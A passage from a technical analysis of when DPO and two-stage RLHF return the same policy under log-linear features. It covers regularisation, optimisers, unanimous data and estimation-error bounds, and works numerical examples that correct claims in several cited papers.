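for θ*, where ω* is the true reward parameter. Transposing turns rows into columns, so the equation has a solution for every ω* exactly when the row space of Φ lies inside the row space of Ψ. The row space of Φ is the span of φ, written as vectors. Gopalan and colleagues use this orientation when they describe the implicit rewards near the starting policy. They put the gradients of its log-probabilities in the columns of a matrix A and take the column space of Aᵀ, which is the row space of A. For a log-linear policy, these gradients are the policy features minus their average under the starting policy.

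The corrected condition is still stronger than necessary, because it doesn't allow for terms that depend only on the prompt. For example, let φ be 1 on A and 0 on B, and let ψ be 0 on A and 1 on B. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) span different lines, so the condition fails, but the reward gaps agree if θ − θ₀ = −ω/β.

Three more details in the proof need repair:

- The equation lacks a factor of 1/β on the right-hand side. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, but it changes θ*. The distance from θ₀ to θ* grows as β falls, so a fixed bound on the size of θ, which their policy class has, can exclude the optimal policy at low temperatures.
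- The appendix version assumes from the start that the optimal policy is log-linear, which is what the lemma sets out to prove. The version in the main text rightly omits this assumption.
- The appendix gives Ψ as many rows as Φ, although the two feature lists may differ in length.

The lemma also matters for two-stage RLHF. Nika and colleagues use it in their error bound for that method to conclude that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Their theorem assumes only that the true reward is linear, and the surrounding section adds that the optimal policy for the true reward is log-linear. Neither assumption guarantees that the optimal policy for the fitted reward is in the class. For instance, if all answers are equally good, the reference policy is optimal and belongs to the class, but chance variation in the choices will give a fitted reward whose optimal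 policy may be outside it.

A separate problem is that their DPO loss leaves β out of the term for the reference policy, as the previous section noted. In the example with 100 comparisons of two answers, θ₀ was −1.386, β was 0.5 and the fitted reward gap was 1.099. The correct loss has its minimum at θ₀ + 1.099/β = 0.811, where A has probability 0.69. The printed loss has its minimum at (θ₀ + 1.099)/β = −0.575, where A has probability 0.36.

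### Mixed and redundant features

The two lists still match if only one of them includes a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length in words. But the product of prompt length and answer length can't be in only one list, because it varies between answers to the same prompt.

Mixing the features by an invertible matrix also preserves the match. Suppose the reward has two features, accuracy φ₁ and brevity φ₂, and the policy features are ψ₁ = φ₁ + φ₂ and ψ₂ = φ₁ − φ₂. With β = 1 and θ₀ = 0, reward weights of 1 and 0.5 correspond to policy weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both routes return the same policy, but the policy's second weight alone doesn't show how important brevity is. If the policy had only ψ₁, accuracy and brevity would always have equal weight, and the match would fail.

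With redundant features, each reward still has exactly one optimal policy, but more than one parameter gives that policy. If the policy for the earlier 100 comparisons has one feature that marks A and another that marks B, its log-odds of A against B are θ_A − θ_B, which must equal 0.811 under both routes. The parameters (0.811, 0), (0, −0.811) and (100.811, 100) all satisfy this and give A probability 0.692, so the correspondence between ω and θ is no longer one to one. The number of features can therefore overstate how much a class can express. The class can set only as many independent gaps as the rank of its centred features, which is 1 here.

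Giving each answer its own indicator feature produces a tabular policy, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats as a special case of the log-linear class. Adding the same number to every weight leaves the tabular DPO loss unchanged, so the loss can curve upward only in other directions. The paper's error bound for log-linear DPO therefore measures curvature on a subspace of the parameters.

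### Reference policies outside the class

So far the reference policy has belonged to the log-linear class. If it doesn't, the implicit reward of a log-linear policy is, up to a prompt-only term,

β θ · ψ(x,y) − β log μ(y|x).

As θ varies, these functions form the span of ψ shifted by −β log μ. A linear reward class always contains the zero reward. The shifted set contains it, up to a prompt-only term, only if log μ lies in the span of ψ up to such a term, meaning that μ is log-linear in ψ. So if μ is not log-linear in ψ, no choice of reward features satisfies the condition.

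In the earlier example, with policy feature (2, 1, 0) and reference policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the routes returned different policies. The difference is clearest when judges split 50 to 50 on every pair. The reward model then fits ω̂ = 0, and the best unrestricted policy is the reference policy itself. DPO can't represent a zero reward here. With β = 1 it returns the uniform policy, whose implicit rewards give a 3/4 probability that judges prefer A to B.

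Using the class from the previous section whose policies are proportional to μ(y|x) exp(θ · ψ(x,y)) fixes this problem. For any μ that gives every answer some probability, the implicit reward of such a policy is β θ · ψ(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the span condition is the only one still needed.

The repair works because log μ enters the policy with a fixed coefficient of 1. Nika and colleagues instead treat the reference term as a dummy variable that adds one dimension to the regression. Fitting its coefficient would give the policy class the extra feature log μ, which the reward class lacks. In the three-answer example with this reference policy, log μ and (2, 1, 0) together can express every reward gap. DPO would return (0.26, 0.66, 0.08) on the original 300 comparisons, compared with (0.33, 0.56, 0.11) for both routes when the coefficient is fixed.

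*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) claims that, for log-linear policies, the policy is realisable exactly when the reward is. This holds if the reference policy μ is also in the log-linear class. Otherwise, a log-linear optimal policy implies a reward that includes −β log μ, which no linear reward in the same features can reproduce.

### Answers that nobody compared

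The loss depends only on the answers in the data, but the policy assigns probability to every possible answer. Two feature lists can therefore agree on every compared pair and produce identical losses, yet lead to different policies.

Suppose judges compare A with B 100 times, prefer A 75 times and never see C. The reward feature is (1, 0, 0). The policy feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, with some value c for C. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the two losses are equal for every parameter value, and both have their minimum at ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The optimal policy for the fitted reward is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). DPO's policy depends on c:

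| Policy feature of C | DPO policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| −1 | (0.69, 0.23, 0.08) |
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.23, 0.08, 0.69) |

When c is 2, DPO gives most of the probability to an answer that no judge saw. The comparisons provide no evidence against this, because all three rows fit them equally well. The spans must therefore match on every answer the policy could produce, and equal losses on the training data don't show that they do.

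Even with identical features, the two routes can produce different policies when the data leave some reward gaps undetermined. Suppose the reward and the policy each have one feature for each of A, B and C, and the comparisons fix the gap between A and B at ln 3 but place no constraint on C. A developer who sets the rewards of B and C to zero gets the policy (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). One who picks the fitted reward with the smallest weights, (0.549, −0.549, 0), gets (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). Both rewards maximise the likelihood. Rawat makes the general point that comparisons identify reward differences only on the answers they cover. Matched features still guarantee that both routes have the same set of best-fitting policies, but each route may pick a different one.

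*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* gives a bound in which the number of comparisons required is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue, on the relevant subspace, of the covariance matrix of the compared feature differences. In the example with three separate features, that subspace has two dimensions, one for each independent gap. Comparisons of A with B cover only one of them, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and no number of such comparisons would be enough. Even a few comparisons of C with A or B would make the eigenvalue positive.

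## Penalties, optimisers and one-sided data under matched features

The proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF agree assumed that the parameters can take any value, that developers solve every optimisation problem exactly, and that a best fit exists. In practice developers cap or penalise the parameters and stop training early, and some datasets have no best fit. Any of these could make the two methods give different results even when the features match. To check, we give the reward and the policy the same features φ, let θ₀ be the reference policy's parameter, and translate each change between the reward parameter ω and the policy parameter θ using ω = β(θ − θ₀).

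### Size limits and squared penalties

Nika and colleagues require ‖ω‖ ≤ F for the reward parameter and ‖θ‖ ≤ B for the policy parameter. These limits do not correspond. The limit on ω allows exactly the policies with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ F/β, a ball centred on the reference policy that shrinks as β grows. The limit on θ gives a ball centred on θ = 0, the uniform policy.

In the example where A won 75 of 100 comparisons, θ₀ was −1.386, and at β = 0.5 the fits were ω̂ = 1.099 and θ̂ = 0.811. If a developer limits both parameters to absolute values of at most 1, the reward model's fit becomes ω = 1, and the second stage gives A probability 0.649. DPO's fit already satisfies |θ| ≤ 1, so A keeps probability 0.692. The DPO limit equivalent to |ω| ≤ 1 is |θ − θ₀| ≤ 2, under which DPO gives 0.649 too. The limit |θ| ≤ 1 also excludes the reference policy.

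Nika and colleagues also require rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The gap between two rewards is then at most 1, so the predicted share of wins is at most 0.731, which is too low to match A's 75 wins. Under the same restriction, DPO could move the log-odds of two answers by at most 1/β from their value under the reference policy.

Squared penalties follow the same pattern. If a developer adds (λ/2)‖ω‖² to the reward model's loss to keep the weights small, substitution gives

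L_RM(ω) + (λ/2)‖ω‖² = L_DPO(θ) + (λβ²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The matching penalty for DPO has its weight multiplied by β², and it pulls θ towards θ₀. Ordinary weight decay pulls θ towards zero instead. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the choice matters a good deal:

| Term added to the loss | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| None, either route | 0.692 |
| 0.05 ω² in the reward model | 0.522 |
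| 0.0125 (θ − θ₀)² in DPO | 0.522 |
| 0.05 (θ − θ₀)² in DPO | 0.351 |
| 0.05 θ² in DPO | 0.567 |

In Bayesian terms, the matching rows correspond to the same prior, because a normal prior on ω with mean zero and variance v is equivalent to a normal prior on θ with mean θ₀ and variance v/β².

If the two feature lists match without being identical, the penalty changes too. In the earlier example, the reward had features for accuracy and brevity, and the policy had their sum and difference. There ‖ω‖² equals 2β²‖θ − θ₀‖², so the penalty's weight is twice what it would be with identical lists. A less symmetrical mixture would penalise some directions of θ more than others.

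With a vanishing penalty on ω in one route and the corresponding penalty on θ − θ₀ in the other, the two routes also agree when the comparisons leave some reward gaps undetermined. Both give the fit with the smallest reward weights.

### Step sizes and early stopping

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to θ is β times the gradient of the reward loss with respect to ω. A gradient step of size s on θ therefore changes θ by sβ times the reward gradient, which changes ω = β(θ − θ₀) by sβ² times that gradient. So gradient descent on θ with step size s follows the same path as gradient descent on ω with step size sβ², if they start at corresponding points. DPO training normally starts at the reference policy, which corresponds to a reward model with all weights at zero.

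At β = 0.5, the step size for θ must be four times the step size for ω. In the two-answer example, three steps of size 1 take the reward model from 0 to ω = 0.580, for which the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.444. Three DPO steps of size 4 reach the same policy, but three of size 1 give A a probability of only 0.262. A developer who stops both runs early at the same learning rate would see a difference between the methods that comes entirely from the units of θ.

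The learning rates in Nika and colleagues fit this rule. Their Theorem 5.1, on reward fitting, uses a step size of 1/exp(2F), which does not depend on β, and their Theorem 5.3, on DPO, uses one of order 1/β². But their convergence rates seem to disagree with the rule. After t steps on n comparisons, the bound on the squared error is of order (1 − 1/n)^t for reward fitting and (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t for DPO, which suggests that for small β, DPO needs about 1/β times as many steps.

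With matched features, DPO does not converge more slowly than the reward model. If it starts at the reference policy, uses the rescaled step and obeys the limit ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ F/β, its squared error is the reward model's divided by β², so Theorem 5.1 already gives a bound of order (1/β²)(1 − 1/n)^t. The paper's slower rate for DPO comes from how it bounds the error and from the different limits it places on the parameters. Both methods also start at random points in the paper, so their paths generally differ until they converge.

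Adam needs a different conversion. It divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's size, so the factor β in the DPO gradient cancels. A step of size s on θ then moves ω by about sβ, so the DPO step has to be 1/β times the reward model's step for the changes in ω to match.

Two-stage RLHF also has to optimise the policy against the fitted reward, a stage that DPO doesn't have. If a developer does this by natural gradient ascent, which rescales each gradient by the curvature of the policy class, the parameter of a log-linear policy moves in a straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + ω̂/β. Stopping a fraction α of the way gives the parameter θ₀ + αω̂/β, which defines the optimal policy at temperature β/α. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, stopping halfway gives A probability 0.429, the same as full optimisation at β = 1.

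Nika and colleagues analyse a similar update and prove that the shortfall in regularised value shrinks like exp(−t)/β. Their proof assumes that the policy feature matrix has full column rank, which requires at least as many policy features as there are pairs of a sampled prompt and a possible answer. That is close to giving every answer its own parameter. With matched features, the developer can avoid this shortfall by computing θ₀ + ω̂/β directly.

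### Data in which one answer always wins

Suppose A wins all 100 comparisons. The log-likelihood is 100 log σ(g), where g is the reward gap, and it keeps rising towards zero as g grows. No finite reward parameter maximises it. The DPO loss is the negative of the same function, with β(θ − θ₀) in place of the reward parameter, so no finite θ minimises it. In both fits the gap keeps growing for as long as training lasts, and the policy approaches one that always answers A.

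The drift is slow. Let T be the step size on ω times the number of steps. For small steps starting from g = 0, the gap after training of length T solves g + e^g = 1 + T. The reference policy here gives A probability 0.2:

| Training length T | Reward gap g | Probability of A, β = 2 | Probability of A, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.426 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.711 | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.887 | above 0.9999 |
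| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.962 | above 0.9999 |

The table holds for both routes, but for DPO, β² times the DPO step replaces the step on ω. A higher temperature only delays the approach to a deterministic policy. A penalty prevents it: with λ = 0.1 on ω, or its counterpart on θ − θ₀, the gap settles at 1.63, and both routes assign A a probability of 0.361 at β = 2 and 0.868 at β = 0.5.

In general, no finite fit exists when moving ω in some direction raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's in at least one comparison and never lowers it in any other. This happens when an answer has its own feature and appears only as a loser, because lowering its reward always improves the fit.

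One-sided data arise easily when features are high-dimensional. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons, some direction scores every winner above its loser by the same amount. A linear reward on the 4,096-entry hidden state of LLaMA 7B can therefore rank up to 4,096 such comparisons correctly, whatever the judges chose.

Sharing features across prompts can prevent this divergence. Suppose each of 100 prompts has one answer of type A and one of type B, and a judge compares each pair once, so every pair has a unanimous result. If type A wins at 75 prompts and a single feature marks the type at every prompt, the fit is again ω̂ = ln 3. With a separate feature for each prompt, the fits diverge at all 100.

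### The objection that DPO ignores the penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in October 2023) makes an early criticism of DPO based on unanimous data. If judges always prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the other answer probability zero at every temperature. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as the choices get closer to unanimous.

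The problem is common in small samples because every comparison can favour the same response even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges would prefer A, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512).

The argument applies to the fitted reward as much as to DPO. Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that the two routes have the same optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a finite minimiser, even if choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their specific objection to DPO is practical. They argue that reward models end up underfitted, partly because developers regularise them, and that an underfitted reward keeps the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so in their view it loses this protection.

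With matched features, DPO can have the same protection. Each method of underfitting the reward considered above (a limit, a squared penalty or early stopping) has an exact counterpart in θ, and the two versions give the same policy. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb DPO's overfitting. Their objection still matters for developers who regularise a reward model carefully and then run DPO without equivalent regularisation, since DPO will return the more extreme policy.

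Their experiments compare DPO only with their own alternative, so they do not test whether a reward model would have done better. In one experiment, the data are three comparisons in which answer A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The policy has a free parameter for each answer and trains for 18,000 steps with Adam. At every temperature they tried, DPO converges to always answering A. If a separate reward for each answer were fitted to the same comparisons, the gaps between the rewards would also grow without limit.

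Another experiment is meant to show that DPO eliminates an answer that never wins. The printed dataset contains only A beating B and B beating A. C's parameter cancels from the loss on both comparisons, so neither DPO nor the paper's alternative would change it. The stated result needs at least one comparison that C loses. If A also beats C once and the reference is uniform, the probabilities of A, B and C approach (0.5, 0.5, 0) under both DPO and two-stage RLHF, at every temperature.

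The appendix has a more realistic case with 1,000 answers, judges who are indifferent between them, and 1,000 random comparisons. The best policy is the uniform reference, but DPO concentrates on a few lucky answers. Each answer has on average one win and one loss, so by chance roughly 230 of the 1,000 should lose every comparison they enter, and about as many should win every one. A table of 1,000 fitted rewards would have the same problem.

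Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For each recorded choice, IPO pulls the change in log-odds from the reference policy towards 1/(2β), or equivalently the implicit reward gap towards ½. The fit is therefore finite even when the data are unanimous. If every choice favours A and the reference is uniform, A gets probability 0.562 at β = 2 and 0.731 at β = 0.5.

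This remedy also works for two-stage RLHF. A developer can fit the reward model by least squares, with a target gap of ½ for every recorded win, and with matched features the second stage returns IPO's policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, accordingly describe IPO as a response to overfitting in both DPO and RLHF. They also find that, for any fixed distribution used to sample the compared answers, there are preferences for which IPO doesn't give the top rank to an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time.

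### Must the optimal policy prefer the preferred answer?

A more recent claim would make the equivalence fail far more often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write δ for the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. For the policy that is optimal under the true reward,

δ* = δ_ref + (reward gap)/β,

where δ_ref is the value under the reference policy. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, δ* is negative and the optimal policy still favours it. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ* > 0 for every comparison in the data.

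The two-answer example at β = 2 contradicts this. Dividing the reward gap, ln 3, by β gives 0.549, and adding that to δ_ref = −1.386 gives δ* = −0.837. The condition fails, yet both routes give A the same probability. That probability is only 0.302, even though A wins 75% of the comparisons.

Yang and colleagues do not define equivalence separately, but their proof treats the methods as equivalent when the optimal policy for the true reward also minimises the DPO loss. The two halves of the proof use different kinds of data. To prove that the condition is sufficient, they argue that the optimal policy minimises the loss because it reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The argument requires each answer to win its expected share of comparisons, here 75 for A and 25 for B. With such data, it works whether δ* is positive or negative.

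The proof that the condition is necessary takes a comparison that violates it, raises the preferred answer's log-odds by 2ε at that prompt, and calculates that the loss falls. But the calculation counts only wins by the preferred answer. In the example, ε = 0.1 raises the implicit reward gap from 1.099 to 1.499 and lowers the loss on each of A's wins from 0.288 to 0.202. It also raises the loss on B's wins, by enough that the average loss over all 100 comparisons rises from 0.562 to 0.576. The policy that gives A probability 0.302 already minimised the loss.

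The calculation does not depend on the violated condition, so with one-sided labels it would apply to any reference policy. Suppose the reference is uniform and A wins every recorded comparison. The condition holds, but DPO still drifts towards always answering A. The fitted reward drifts too, so two-stage RLHF does not return the optimal policy for the true reward either. Yang and colleagues compare DPO fitted to data with RLHF given the true reward. Their perturbation also changes the policy at only one prompt, which is usually impossible for a log-linear policy with features shared across prompts.

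The condition does identify cases where the penalty leaves the policy favouring the answer that people reject. For A to reach even odds at β = 2, the implicit reward gap would have to be 2.77, which predicts that A wins 94% of comparisons instead of 75%. Yang and colleagues call such a policy pathological when DPO produces it and an optimal trade-off when RLHF does. With matched features, both methods produce the same policy, and a developer who dislikes it can lower β or start from a better reference.

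They report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term in δ* averages only 0.20, while δ_ref has a standard deviation of 46.69. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and does not measure disagreement between DPO and two-stage RLHF.

Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss, so the policy must favour the preferred answer more strongly. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. CPO's lead was larger when they first trained the reference model on rejected answers. With 20% of the data used this way, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO.

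This is evidence that a margin can help when the reference policy is poor. It does not bear on the equivalence, because none of the methods compared was two-stage RLHF. The margin depends only on the reference policy's probabilities for the two answers, so a developer could also subtract it in the reward model's loss. With matched features, the second stage would then return CPO's policy.

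## Estimation error when the two routes give the same policy

Nika and colleagues derive different error rates for the two routes. They assume that the true reward is linear, its optimal policy is log-linear and every optimisation problem is solved exactly. Under these assumptions, they put the shortfall of two-stage RLHF at order √(d_R/n) (Theorem 4.1) and that of DPO at order d_P/(βn) (Theorem 4.2), where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features and n is the number of comparisons. When d_R = d_P, they infer that RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many.

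With matched features this can't be right, because both routes return the same policy from the same data. The policy has only one shortfall, and the two rates are upper bounds on it that come from different arguments. Each bound therefore applies to both methods. With 100 features and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bounds are:

| Comparisons n | √(d/n) | d/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
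| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The smaller bound is the better guide to both routes. The bounds cross at n = d/β², which is n = d when β = 1. Both bounds equal 1 there, which is the most any policy can lose in plain reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. So at this temperature, neither bound is informative when n < d, the range where Nika and colleagues favour RLHF.

### The shortfall is quadratic in the error

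Let ω* be the true reward parameter and θ* = θ₀ + ω*/β the parameter of the optimal policy π*. Both routes return the fitted policy π̂, with parameter θ̂ = θ₀ + ω̂/β. By the decomposition of the regularised value in the first section, π̂ falls short of the best regularised value by

β Σ ρ(x) KL( π̂(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

For log-linear policies, the divergence at one prompt is

KL(π̂‖π*) = A(θ*) − A(θ̂) − (θ* − θ̂) · ∇A(θ̂),

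where A is the log of the normalising sum. This is the height of the convex function A at θ* above its tangent at θ̂. Near θ* it depends only on the curvature of A, which is the covariance matrix of the features. Write C for the covariance of φ under π* at each prompt, averaged over prompts. Then

shortfall ≈ (β/2) (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ C (θ̂ − θ*) = (1/2β) (ω̂ − ω*)ᵀ C (ω̂ − ω*).

Halving the parameter error therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

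Take two answers, A and B, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, and suppose that people prefer A 75% of the time. The fitted policy gives A a probability equal to its observed share of wins. If A happens to win 80 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, an error of 0.288. The policy then gives A probability 0.80 instead of 0.75, which lowers the regularised value by 0.0070. The quadratic approximation to this loss is 0.0078.

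### Where the two proofs diverge

The DPO proof by Nika and colleagues starts from this identity. It replaces the curvature of A with a constant upper bound, so the shortfall is at most β times a constant multiple of the squared error in θ. Errors in θ are errors in ω divided by β, so the squared error is of order d_P/(β²n). The bound on the shortfall is therefore of order d_P/(βn). The appendix misprints the squared error as d/(βn), which would cancel β from the final result.

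The RLHF proof compares the policies through the fitted reward r̂. It splits the shortfall into three differences: the value of π* under r* minus its value under r̂, the value of π* minus that of π̂ when both are scored with r̂, and the value of π̂ under r̂ minus its value under r*. The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, so the proof drops it. The KL penalties cancel in the other two, leaving

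Σ ρ(x) Σ [π*(y|x) − π̂(y|x)] [r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)].

This expression is still quadratic because both brackets shrink as n grows. Substituting the closed form for each reward gives β times the sum of KL(π̂‖π*) and KL(π*‖π̂), which is about twice the true shortfall. In the example, the expression equals 0.05 × 0.288 = 0.0144.

The next step loses the faster rate. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of two lengths, and then bounds the length for the policies by a constant. Only the reward error still shrinks, at order √(d_R/n). In the example, the equivalent step would use only the fact that two probabilities differ by at most 1, which gives a bound of 0.288, about 41 times the actual shortfall.

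The proof also adds a term of order 1/√n because the second stage uses a sample of prompts instead of the full distribution ρ. With matched features this term is zero, since the second stage returns θ̂ for any set of prompts. Nika and colleagues also assume independent data for the two stages and suggest splitting the dataset. Splitting has no benefit here, and fitting the reward to only half of the comparisons would roughly double the expected shortfall.

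In Theorem 4.1, Nika and colleagues claim that the rate √(d_R/n) is also a lower bound. They rely on a theorem by Zhu and colleagues: for any method that picks a policy from n comparisons, including DPO, there is some problem on which the policy's expected reward falls short of the best by at least order √(d_R/n). This theorem is consistent with the faster rate because it concerns reward without the KL penalty, and because the hard problem can change with n.

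Suppose two answers differ in reward by 1/√n. After n comparisons, the worse answer still often looks better, and a method that always gives the better-looking answer then loses 1/√n in plain reward. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the regularised policy stays close to even odds whichever answer looks better, so its expected shortfall in regularised value is only about 1/(2n).

Another problem with the lower bound is that the appendix sets the reference policy equal to the policy with the highest plain reward. A log-linear reference policy gives every answer some probability, so it can have the highest plain reward only if all answers to each prompt are equally good, in which case no policy loses any reward.

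### The common error in large samples

When the true reward is linear and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, standard theory gives the distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate. In large samples ω̂ is approximately normal around ω*, with covariance I⁻¹/n. I is the Fisher information per comparison, which measures how precisely one comparison pins down the reward parameter:

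I = average of σ′(gap) Δφ Δφᵀ.

Here Δφ is the difference in features between the two answers, the gap is their true reward difference, and σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The average runs over the compared pairs. Taking the expectation of the quadratic form gives

expected shortfall ≈ trace(C I⁻¹) / (2βn).

Calculating in the DPO parameter θ gives the same result. The information about θ is β²I, so the covariance of θ̂ is I⁻¹/(β²n), and multiplying by β/2 gives 1/(2βn) times the trace. Shi and colleagues also find "no difference in sample complexity" for linear rewards and log-linear policies on shared features. They do prove a difference for sparse rewards and policies that choose token by token.

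In the two-answer example, I = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. At β = 1, the optimal policy also gives A probability 0.75, so C = 0.1875, the trace is 1 and the expected shortfall is 1/(2n). For 100 comparisons, the formula gives 0.0050, and averaging over every possible number of wins gives 0.00504. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives A probability 0.9, so C = 0.09 and the trace is 0.48. Since 2β = 1, the expected shortfall is 0.48/n.

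| Temperature β | Probability of A under π* | Expected shortfall | With C replaced by its maximum, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.31/n | 0.33/n |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.50/n | 0.67/n |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.48/n | 1.33/n |
| 0.25 | 0.988 | 0.13/n | 2.67/n |

The last column follows the 1/β pattern of Theorem 4.2, but the actual error doesn't. At low temperature the policy almost always gives A, so a moderate error in the reward gap hardly changes the policy. The bound doesn't reflect this because it treats the curvature as constant.

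The formula applies only when the reward error is small compared with β, which takes well over 1/β² comparisons. At β = 0.25 and n = 100 it gives 0.0013, while the true average is about 0.0018. Samples that underestimate the gap lead to much larger losses than samples that overestimate it.

The trace also depends on how often each pair of answers is compared. Suppose three answers are equally good, each has its own feature, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the expected shortfall is 4/(3n). If they compare only A with B and B with C, equally often, it is 16/(9n), so they need a third more comparisons for the same accuracy. Both routes have the same expected shortfall in each case.

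A developer can therefore reduce the error of both routes by choosing better pairs. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampling scheme that makes the covariance of the estimate small in the directions where the regularised value is most sensitive. Part of the time, the scheme draws both answers from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one from a version of the policy tilted towards answers with high implicit reward and the other from a version tilted away from them. Pairs with large reward gaps provide less information about the parameter, so the scheme draws more of them to compensate. With a single prompt, this makes I proportional to C near the optimum.

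This aligns the directions but does not guarantee the smallest trace. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the scheme pairs an answer with itself 56% of the time, and the expected shortfall is 1.125/n. Always comparing A with B gives 0.5/n. Identical pairs are much rarer with long texts. Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama-3.1-8B, using a trained reward model in place of human judges. They reported that alternating data collection with DPO reduced annotation and computing by more than 40%.

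### Sharper rates for the regularised objective

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, trace the slow rate in earlier theory to the first-order step also used in the RLHF proof above. That step bounds the shortfall by the average absolute reward error times a coefficient for how well the reference policy covers other policies. They replace it with a second-order bound, the variance of the reward error under a policy between the fitted and optimal ones, divided by β. Their lemma is stated as an equality but omits a factor between 0 and 1. It still holds as an upper bound, which is all the argument needs.

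They then prove that, for a small enough target shortfall ε, on the order of log N/(βε) comparisons are enough. N measures the size of the reward class, and for linear rewards log N grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. They also show that for every algorithm, some problem requires at least the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε² comparisons, up to a constant. Solving these two expressions for the shortfall after n comparisons gives the two rates of Nika and colleagues, and no method can guarantee a shortfall below the smaller rate, up to a constant.

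The upper bound is for a two-round procedure. Developers first collect a number of pairs proportional to 1/β² from the reference policy and fit a reward. They then sample more pairs from the policy that is optimal for that reward and refit on all the pairs. The first round makes the reward error smaller than β, so the second round samples the answers that matter for the optimal policy. The required number of pairs also grows exponentially with the bound on the rewards.

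Zhao and colleagues fit a reward model because they can keep its values bounded, which they say isn't possible for DPO. With matched features, the same is possible for DPO, because a limit on ‖θ − θ₀‖ corresponds exactly to a limit on ‖ω‖. With this limit, DPO would return the same policy in both rounds, so the guarantee covers DPO too.

Later work removes the need for a second round. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-regularised learning from a fixed dataset needs on the order of 1/ε samples, as long as the data cover the optimal policy. It also extends the analysis to preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier proofs discard the KL term and so give rates that are too slow for the regularised objective.

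### The gap between regularised and plain reward

Nika and colleagues measure performance by plain reward, although both methods optimise the regularised value. Their theorems therefore contain an extra term,

D(π) = (highest plain reward) − (highest regularised value) − β KL(π‖μ).

D is the reward the optimal regularised policy loses by staying near the reference policy. More comparisons don't reduce it. In the two-answer example, always giving A earns ln 3 ≈ 1.099 more than always giving B. The optimal policy earns less than always giving A, by 0.275 at β = 1, 0.110 at β = 0.5 and 0.013 at β = 0.25. With 100 comparisons at β = 1, estimation error adds only 0.005, so nearly all the shortfall in plain reward comes from the penalty.

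Both routes return the same policy, so D is the same for both, but it varies with the data. If A wins 80 comparisons instead of 75, the fitted policy's regularised value is 0.0070 below the optimum, but its plain reward is 0.879, compared with 0.824 for the optimal regularised policy. With 70 wins, its plain reward is only 0.769. These differences in plain reward are of order 1/√n because the optimal regularised policy doesn't maximise plain reward, so small changes to the policy can raise or lower that reward. Lemma 4.3 of Nika and colleagues, which bounds D for DPO, lists only a remainder of order d_P/n^1.5, but the last inequality in its proof also contains a term of order 1/√n.

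They also argue that RLHF can remove D by setting β to zero, while DPO can't because its bound divides by β. With matched features, however, a developer can train DPO at any positive temperature and convert θ̂ to a lower temperature with the earlier conversion formula. As that temperature approaches zero, the policy gives only the answers with the highest fitted reward, as two-stage RLHF does. The bound d/(βn) becomes useless in this limit, but the √(d/n) bound still holds for both.

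Nika and colleagues recommend a temperature β of order √(d_P/n) for DPO. At this temperature, DPO's bound matches the RLHF rate and the two bounds cross. A developer who cares about plain reward has to lower β as data accumulate, which gives up the 1/n rate that a fixed temperature allows. Shi and colleagues avoid this complication by comparing the methods on regularised value, the objective both methods share.

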